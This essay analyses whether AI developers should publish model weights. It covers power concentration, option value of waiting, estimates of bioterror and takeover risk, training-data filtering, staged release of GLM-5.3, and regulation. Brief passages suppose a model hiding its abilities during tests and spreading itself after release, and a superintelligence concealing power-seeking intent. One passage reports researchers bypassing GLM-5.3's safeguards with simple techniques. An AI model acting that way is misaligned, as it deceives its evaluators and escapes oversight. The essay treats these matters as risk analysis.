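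*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23 that would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. A developer can do that to models on its own computers but not to downloaded copies. The switch would also let whoever controls it cut off everyone who depends on the model, as the June order did.

### Do open models really disperse power?

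In August, Amodei and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, took up the dispute in public. Sacks wrote that Amodei considered the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology itself, because models improve as developers spend more on building them. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's view that open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He thought courts and well-designed rules could restrain the leading companies, and said Anthropic supported exemptions for smaller ones. Sacks replied that a new regulator would make companies wait for approval and favour those that could afford to comply.

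Amodei is right that equal access to weights doesn't mean equal power. Open weights reduce the inequality but still leave a large gap. If a company with 100,000 processors and a university with 100 download the same model, the company can run about 1,000 copies for every one the university runs. But if the model were closed and its owner refused the university access, the university could run none.

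Konwinski, who wants more openness, similarly concedes that training a new leading model costs billions of dollars and that universities can't get enough computing power. Konwinski therefore proposes a public research centre with its own large computers, but admits that even a well-funded one would not match the biggest companies' budgets. The 2024 Chatham House essay noted that customers of the few AI providers indirectly pay an even smaller number of cloud companies. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Power over models might then spread more widely without any wider spread of power over hardware.

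Open models may also shift influence between countries. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Their developers decide how the models answer political questions and whether and when to release the next version. They have less control over users than a closed provider does, because they can't switch off copies people already have, and users can retrain them. Artzi thinks many models could also keep people from drifting towards a single way of thinking, but not if everyone downloads the same few.

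An open model can protect people who lose access to a closed one, even if it isn't as good. Suppose a hospital gets 100 units of benefit a year from a closed model and would get 85 from an open one. If it loses the closed model and has the open one ready, its benefit falls by 15 units instead of 100. It hardly matters here if the open model is a few months behind. The hospital needs hardware to run the open model on, or a hosting company unaffected by the order or outage that cut off the closed one.

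The lag matters much more if someone tries to seize power. If AI capability, measured on some suitable scale, doubles every T months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is about 19% ahead, and a rival with more computers could make up the difference. If AI began to automate its own development and capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader eight times as capable as the rival. The best open model would still keep its users from being cut off, but it would do little to restrain the leader.

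## When is a wider spread of outcomes a reason not to release?

Publishing a model and keeping it closed can each widen the spread of outcomes, so a developer can't decide just by picking the option with less variance. The developer also has to consider the average outcome, because more variance makes disaster more likely if things would otherwise probably go well, and less likely if they would probably go badly.

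### Variance can help or hurt

Score the outcomes so that anything below 0 is a disaster, and suppose they follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of disaster is

Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below z.

| Average (illustration) | Standard deviation | Chance of disaster (below 0) | Chance of a result below −2 |
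|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 2% | almost 0% |
| +1 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| −1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

Doubling the standard deviation makes disaster about seven times as likely when the average is +1. When the average is −1, it raises the chance of escaping disaster from 2% to 16%, but also raises the chance of a result below −2 by the same amount. The case for a wider spread is therefore strongest when all disasters are equally bad, as with human extinction. It is weaker for pandemics, because one that kills a billion people is much worse than one that kills a million.

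If outcomes follow a bell curve, more variance reduces the chance of disaster only when disaster is already more likely than not. Doubling the standard deviation raises a 30% chance of disaster to 40%, but lowers a 70% chance to 60%. Some AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 70% or more. If they are right, more variance would reduce the risk in this model even if the average outcome stayed the same.

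A release usually changes the average as well. If it doubled the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1, the average would have to rise from +1 to +2 to keep the chance of disaster at 2%. With the same doubling, a release that lowered the average from −1 to −1.5 would still cut the chance of disaster from 98% to 93%.

### Companies that one person controls

The same disagreement came up in an online forum exchange about AI companies that one person controls. One participant thought it was comparatively good that Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and that xAI follows Elon Musk's wishes. The participant's reasoning was that neither man wants to die, so either might change course in an emergency, while perhaps nobody in a corporate bureaucracy could.

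A critic of one-person control argued that it makes companies' policies more variable, and that a company has more power to do harm than good, since it can push the whole field forward by releasing a model but can't make everyone else pause. A defender of one-person control agreed that it adds variance, but thought this would help if the default course was likely to be disastrous, because it would create some chance of a better result.

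The critic then compared a world where developers take very different approaches to safety with one where they all behave alike. If a careful company reduces risk as much as a reckless one increases it, both worlds are equally risky. But if recklessness has the larger effect, one reckless company can outweigh several careful ones.

Suppose one person controls each of ten companies, and each company is equally likely to lower the world's risk of disaster by 1 percentage point or raise it by 3. If committees would have left the risk unchanged, one-person control raises it by 10 points on average and lowers it in only about 5% of cases. Someone who thought disaster was already certain would have nothing to lose and might want that 5% chance, but anyone less pessimistic should prefer the committees. The critic's argument is about the average outcome, which varied choices make worse whenever the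 harm from bad choices exceeds the benefit from good ones.

The critic also thought that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had worse safety records than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where control is more diffuse. That is weak evidence, since the six companies differ in many other ways. Another participant pointed out that committees can fail too. If the evidence of danger is unclear and each member has a 40% chance of voting to slow down, a nine-member committee that decides by majority will slow down only 27% of the time. If any one member could force a slowdown, it would slow down 99% of the time.

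Everyone who downloads a model's weights has this kind of control over their own copy. Someone can remove the safeguards from a copy and share it, but a careful user can't restore them in other people's copies. In that respect the critic's asymmetry applies strongly to open models. Careful users can still do a lot of good in other ways, such as repairing software, so the overall effect depends on the offense-defense balance.

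### What is it worth to wait?

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarises two classic treatments of such choices. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, staying free to act on new information has extra value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option.

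Suppose a release has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Publishing now is worth +2 on average, which is better than never publishing. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, the developer could wait and publish only in the good one. Even if the delay cut the benefit by a fifth, to +8, waiting would be worth 80% of 8, or +6.4 on average.

The spread makes a big difference here. If the possible results were +4 and −6 with the same probabilities, the average would still be +2, but waiting would be worth only about +2.6. **When a release is irreversible and information is on the way, a wider spread is therefore a reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about the average.**

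In the wider gamble, waiting is better if the tests catch the bad case at least 27% of the time, assuming they never reject a good model. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting is worth only +0.4.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a similar result for a whole economy. In their model, a new technology spreads through many industries and may turn out to be harmful, and some industries can't stop using it afterwards. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. An industry should adopt the technology when

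G > q × λ × η × L

where G is the yearly gain, q is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were coming, η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and L is the resulting loss.

If q is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 25%, the yearly gain must exceed 0.5% of the possible loss. If switching back is impossible, as it nearly is with published weights, the gain must exceed 2% of that loss. Ten years without a disaster would lower q to about 8% and the 2% threshold to about 0.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore favour slow adoption at first and faster adoption later. They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because the possible damage grows with its abilities.

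### When waiting teaches too little

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if they learn only by using it.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year, has a 40% chance of also causing harm of 3 a year, and will be useful for two years. The first year has an expected value of −0.2. If people can see the harm and stop, the second year is worth +0.6 on average, because they continue only if the technology is safe. The total is +0.4, so the technology is worth trying despite the expected loss in the first year. If they can't stop, each year is worth −0.2 on average and the total is −0.4.

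Publishing weights is nearly irreversible. People also learn less from it than Gans's model assumes, because private use leaves little evidence. A developer can instead run the model on its own service, learn from how people use it, and shut it down if necessary. But this won't show what outsiders would do with the weights, so waiting can't remove all the uncertainty.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They consider a company that gets a larger share of a technology's gains than of its harms, and may know more than its regulator. Their solution is for the regulator to limit how much the company can scale up in each period, and to adjust that limit as evidence arrives. This approach gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company knows. Such a limit is harder to apply to open weights, because publishing a model gives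 everyone access at once.

The timing of a delay matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early for safety research with pausing later, when stronger models could help with it. An early pause protects people for longer, but a later one can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the risk before it starts may be too high.

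Delay can also lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence stops ageing. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

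It may still be better to wait while safety improves, but the best delay is short when safety research goes either very quickly or very slowly. With Bostrom's lifespans and a 50% initial risk of killing everyone, the best wait is under two years if research cuts the risk by 90% a year, and about nine years if it cuts the risk by 10% a year. At 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because deaths during the delay would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom's result would change if future generations counted, since extinction would mean they never live. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

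Withholding one model's weights does much less harm than delaying superintelligence, because people can still use closed models. They lose only the extra benefits of open ones, such as wider safety research and protection from losing access. Those benefits may be large, but anyone who blames a delayed open release for the full 170,000 deaths a day is counting benefits that closed models can also provide.

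### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published in June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify this choice. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt asked what would happen if models with that ability were released with open weights.

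Greenblatt expected such models to cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of those deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open models would cover that cost.

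On the other side, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open models could lower that risk by helping outside safety researchers and making more people aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concluded that the benefit probably outweighed the harm.

But Greenblatt refused to campaign for release, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either. Greenblatt thought a company that published such a model without the approval of an impartial, legitimate body would be acting aggressively. If governments and companies seemed likely to handle future risks well, the deaths would not be worth it. Greenblatt's case therefore depends, like the defence of one-person control, on pessimism about what would happen by default.

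### Checking the death toll

Greenblatt wrote that open models would raise the chance of a COVID-like pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, an increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would cause 30,000 expected deaths a year, and it would take an increase of 0.33 points to cause 100,000. The 0.1% and 100,000 figures can both be right if some pandemics would be much worse than COVID-19, and Greenblatt did expect a few extreme events to account for most of the risk.

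Other forecasters expected epidemics to become more likely than Greenblatt did, but one of their estimates implies far fewer deaths per epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps an extra 10% of science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a twentieth of Greenblatt's figure.

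The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

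On a related question, the experts estimated that the risk would rise to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. They estimated that it would fall back to 0.4% if companies kept the best models closed and protected them from jailbreaks, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Since the experts judged these measures together, their answer doesn't show how much keeping the weights closed would achieve on its own.

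A laboratory trial in 2025 gave a more reassuring result. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 12% without the models and 27% with them. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

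The percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial couldn't rule out a modest effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Still, it suggests that a model can do very well on a written virology test without helping a beginner much in the laboratory. If the best open models still offer little practical help, Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths describe a level of ability they haven't yet reached.

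### A tiny change in takeover risk

On Greenblatt's numbers, a very small reduction in the risk of takeover would make up for 100,000 deaths caused by a release. If nearly all the deaths Greenblatt expects from AI would come from a takeover, then a takeover would kill about two-thirds of the world's 8 billion people on average. Reducing its probability by 0.002 percentage points, from 30% to 29.998%, would save about 100,000 lives. If the open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, the reduction would have to be about 0.01 points.

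Nobody can measure an effect that small, and a release could just as easily make takeover more likely. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably harmful. One commenter worried that a wave of bioterrorism would leave society less able to make good decisions at a critical time. The commenter also thought North Korea probably couldn't build a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one. A dangerous model could also hide its abilities during the developer's tests and then spread by itself after its release.

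Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a release lowers the risk of takeover by 0.01 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The average reduction is 0.002 points, just enough to offset one year of deaths. If they are only 55% confident that it lowers the risk, the release causes more deaths on average than it prevents. Because a takeover puts so many lives at stake, the result depends on a small and disputed effect on its likelihood. The evidence that open models speed up safety research supports Greenblatt's side, but nobody has shown that the research lowers the risk overall.

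Commenters also questioned the estimate of deaths from misuse. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would justify such low probabilities.

Greenblatt thought open weights would probably do more harm than good once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. Greenblatt was less sure about models that could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing those would probably be harmful too. Greenblatt would also object to a release that revealed important new methods to competitors. If researchers solved alignment, however,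 Greenblatt might support even very capable open models, depending on the danger from bioweapons.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

In August 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten proposed a different kind of waiting. He doubts that open models can stay legal in the long run but is neutral about them for now. He argues that voters and politicians hate preparing for disasters and often overreact after one, so he would save political effort for dangers where waiting for the first small disaster (a "foreshock") would be too late.

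AI takeover is one of those dangers. A superintelligent system that wanted to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Alexander thinks open models add little to this danger as long as the best closed ones stay about six months ahead. If the closed models were aligned, they could use that time to warn people and prepare defences.

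Hacking, by contrast, would give plenty of warning. Criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Defenders might instead cope with the attacks, and then governments would not have banned a useful technology unnecessarily.

Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects warnings there too. The median number of deaths is zero on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents not carried out by governments, and agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. Alexander expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make the government act.

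However, expected deaths can be high even when the median is zero. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would be zero and the average would be 30,000. Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from rare attacks like that one.

Alexander's own strongest objection is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so perhaps nobody would attempt an attack while AI was only moderately helpful. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years, and with one attempt every two years on average, there would be a 22% chance of no attempt in that time, and so no warning. If it doubled every month, the chance would be 69%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly. Tripling their frequency would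 reduce the 69% to 32%, which is still a large risk. An attempt would also serve as a warning only if investigators worked out that AI had helped.

Alexander's other reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough. That is plausible, but the alarm might not lead to the right response. The programmer antirez argued in July 2026 that the first serious AI incident would very likely happen inside a leading company, either while the company was testing a new model or because someone with access made a mistake. A government reacting to such an incident might regulate closed models and leave open ones alone.

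A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded and could keep training. Alexander thinks people today can use open models but lack the computing power to improve on them. GLM-5.3's gains came entirely from post-training, though, so a well-funded group might manage more than he expects. Waiting for a small disaster is reasonable only if the models already public by then can't be made to cause a much larger one.

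## Which ways of releasing a model reduce the worst outcomes?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer's main chance to prevent the worst outcomes is before release. The developer can limit what the model learns, test the finished model, or let trusted people use it first. Governments can require these steps, or strengthen defences that work whatever model an attacker has.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

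If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the finished model has no hidden knowledge of it for people to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance*, using text about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. Their filter flagged documents containing telltale terms, and a small AI model then selected which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

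The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards only after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. By contrast, Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing knowledge from a trained model.

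Filtering training data mainly makes an amateur less likely to get useful help with a biological weapon. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous documents pasted into a prompt, and an AI agent with a search tool might find some of them by itself.

It is also unclear how well filtering works on the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has established which texts give a model which abilities, or how to find those texts reliably at scale. Even a good filter makes many mistakes on a huge collection. If 10 billion documents included 1 million dangerous ones, a filter that caught 99% of the dangerous documents would still miss 10,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents, it would delete about 100 million, including some that medical researchers would want the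 model to learn from.

Hacking is harder to filter out, because it overlaps with ordinary programming and models can learn it through practice. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding software flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A developer can leave out this kind of training. Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro, but it built that model from Kimi K3. The removal couldn't erase what K3 had already learned, and K3's weights were public anyway.

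The technology company AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on modular training, in which a developer trains a model to store knowledge of a dangerous subject in its own module, a set of weights reserved for that subject. The developer can then publish everything except the module. A vaccine laboratory could use the complete model under supervision, while the public version would lack the dangerous knowledge. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to offer both versions. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown modular training to work only at small scale. It would also fail if the dangerous knowledge spread into the rest of the model, or if somebody leaked the module.

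### Testing before release

Testing can stop a developer from publishing a model that is too dangerous, though it doesn't make the model safer. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to have full access to the weights so they can try to remove the safeguards and train in harmful skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also want developers to repeat the tests whenever the training data, post-training methods or tools change significantly. Such changes can make a model more dangerous, as when GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking after further post-training.

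Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are too dangerous to publish, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test stops 40 dangerous models, and the dangerous share of published models falls from 5% to about 1.2%. It also stops 95 safe models, so about 70% of the models it stops are safe. A stricter pass mark would stop more of the dangerous models and more of the safe ones. Tests may also become less accurate, because models are getting better at detecting them.

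Outsiders can test an open model before its weights are published if the developer first offers it through a service. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for more than a week, and UK AISI and CAISI used that time to examine its hacking skills. The test gave defenders warning, but the testers had no power to stop the release, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In a staged release, a developer gives access to larger and larger groups before publishing the weights. The developer can look for problems while it can still halt the release, and defenders can fix flaws before criminals have the model. This makes a sudden wave of attacks less likely, but it does much less to reduce misuse that begins months after the weights are published.

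Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to complete security tests and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected launch partners would get access first and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously said publicly that it was delaying weights for safety reasons. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't entirely independent of the company.

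Security experts had already tried the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Some of these testers may also have been launch partners. The trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. If software makers fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, as in an earlier example, they would fix about 10% of these, or roughly 250, in two weeks and 75% in six months. But Z.ai might have lost many customers by waiting six months, because Kimi K3 was already public and about as good overall.

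Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model. If Flash has much of the full model's hacking ability, defenders had less than two weeks.

Z.ai said it had safeguarded GLM-5.3 with systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and with training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, which Z.ai published on August 28. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own protected models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it.

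The licence adds little protection. According to a Chinese news report, *GLM-5.3*, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. Smaller hosting companies need no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.3 before and after the two-week delay, so the delay may have improved refusals that were even weaker before. It also gave defenders little extra time. According to AsiaOne, the US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models at hacking, so the delay lengthened defenders' warning by about an eighth. Its most lasting effect may be the precedent, which will make it harder for Z.ai's competitors to say that delaying a release for safety is impractical.

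### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Z.ai chose the length of its own delay. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, had argued that such decisions shouldn't be left to developers alone. They thought open releases had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to publish, at least initially. They made five recommendations:

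1. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too dangerous to release openly at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks before release, including what people could do by fine-tuning the model.
3. They should consider alternatives, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on when to publish each component of a model.
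5. Governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, using tools such as liability law, licensing and fines.

Seger and colleagues expected that some of the withheld models could become safe to publish later, as safeguards and society's defences improved.

The US government chose in 2024 to monitor open models rather than restrict them, because NTIA had found the evidence on their overall effect inconclusive. In its comments to the agency, Johns Hopkins University said it didn't want export controls on models yet, but thought the risk from biologically capable ones was serious enough that the government should have controls ready.

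The two approaches differ most over what to do before there is evidence of harm. Monitoring places almost no burden on open developers and can justify restricting the next model, but it can't undo the release that produced the evidence. It therefore works best for harms that grow gradually, such as fraud, and worst for a single catastrophe.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 tries to turn this judgement into a procedure. It sorts models into three zones.

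| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have altered for harmful use | Publish the weights and watch for effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protection | Release in stages or limit who has access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced group could make it do. It weighs these against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model in the red zone today could be in the green zone in three years if hospitals improve their security. Tse and colleagues also want the warning levels set at lower abilities for open models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add protection later.

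The framework asks developers for an overall judgement rather than a score, so two companies could put the same model in different zones, and the more optimistic one would publish. It also gives GLM-5.3 as an example of good staged release, but Z.ai eventually published the full weights, which the framework lists as the treatment for green-zone models. After Anthropic's and Irregular's tests, it is hard to see how altered copies of GLM-5.3 would count as a broadly acceptable risk.

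### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

Europe has gone furthest towards making such steps compulsory. Tse and colleagues describe the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which covers open models that pose systemic risks. The code calls for developers to evaluate these models, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks becomes responsible for it as a provider, but the EU will struggle to enforce this against someone who uploads a model under a false name.

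The United States has no equivalent national rule for open models. Its voluntary testing framework exempts them, but Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June order against Anthropic's closed models relied on export law. A company that had published its weights could not have obeyed such an order.

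In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, whether their models are open or closed. The law doesn't make developers liable for what other people do with modified copies of their models.

China relies more on guidance in this area. A national standards committee, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify forbidden uses. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment for many AI services offered to its public, but that rule doesn't cover a private copy running abroad. According to Tse and colleagues, it remains unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies a model and causes harm.

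### The case against precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that rules such as export controls and duties to prevent misuse fall hardest on open developers, even when they apply to everyone. A closed company can comply with them, but for a developer that publishes its weights, a duty to control users amounts to a ban. Many proposals exempt cheap or small models, but a developer whose model crosses the limit suddenly becomes liable for other people's changes to it, with no clear way to comply.

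The essay also describes repeated proposals in Congress to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and warns that these would make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed model. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Without this approach, it says, users and businesses will have to rent their most important tools from a few companies.

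The demand for confident evidence is the weakest part of this case. Because a release is irreversible, even uncertain evidence of a very large harm can justify a short delay. The essay's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages has also become much less plausible for hacking, though this is less clear for biology. Its point about unequal burdens is stronger, because a rule that requires tests before release treats open and closed developers much more equally than one that requires control afterwards.

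The essay also objects to treating the model as the main defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of known dangerous ones and verify who is buying it. These defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

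Defences such as DNA screening reduce the danger from a release but don't remove the reason for caution. Suppose terrorists would make 10 serious attempts at a biological attack in a decade without a dangerous open model and 20 with it. If screening stops 80% of attempts, two would get through without the model and four with it.

| Attempts that get past the DNA suppliers (illustration) | No screening | Screening |
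|---|---|---|
| Model stays closed | 10 | 2 |
| Model is open | 20 | 4 |

In this example, screening prevents more attacks than keeping the model closed does. But even with screening, releasing the model doubles the number of attacks from two to four, so the safest choice is to screen and keep the model closed. Screening also depends on how many suppliers do it, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

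The two camps are closer on testing than on restrictions. If rules are necessary, AI Frontiers would accept independent evaluation before release, results shared with government institutes, and a written explanation of the decision to publish. Amodei also wants testing before release, but he would require models to pass. The two camps still disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

### What can one country's rules achieve?

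Most of the strongest open models come from China, so an American ban on publishing weights would have little effect on what attackers can download. If one country's developers would publish some ability in month a, and developers elsewhere would publish it in month b, a ban in that country delays the world's access by

max(0, b − a) months

If Chinese developers were going to release an open model with a new hacking ability in March and American developers were going to release one in June, an American ban would not delay the ability's release. A Chinese ban would delay it by three months, and a ban in both countries would delay it until developers in a third country caught up. Chinese open models are currently ahead, so China's decisions matter most, but that would change if American open models took the lead.

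A country can also restrict access to foreign models. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Tse and colleagues think the main places left to check who uses a model are the sites that distribute it and the companies that host it. The United States can legally restrict Hugging Face and American hosts, which would make a dangerous model harder for an amateur to find and run. Those restrictions wouldn't remove the model from ModelScope, a Chinese site, or from private computers, and they would barely hinder a hostile government.

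Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that America compete instead. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers that deliver open models meeting set performance and safety standards, and its agencies would favour those models for suitable work. Closed companies could sell open developers the right to train on their models' answers. Hedlin also thinks America should share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If both countries published leading models, neither could as easily dismiss common rules as an attack on its industry.

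A safer American model would reduce accidents and careless misuse, because many people use a model without changing it much. It wouldn't stop a criminal from choosing a Chinese model with weaker safeguards. To reduce the worst outcomes, Hedlin's plan depends on Chinese developers adopting the same protections. They might adopt a method that requires few extra resources, as filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*, but they have less reason to accept a long delay while a competitor is ready to publish.
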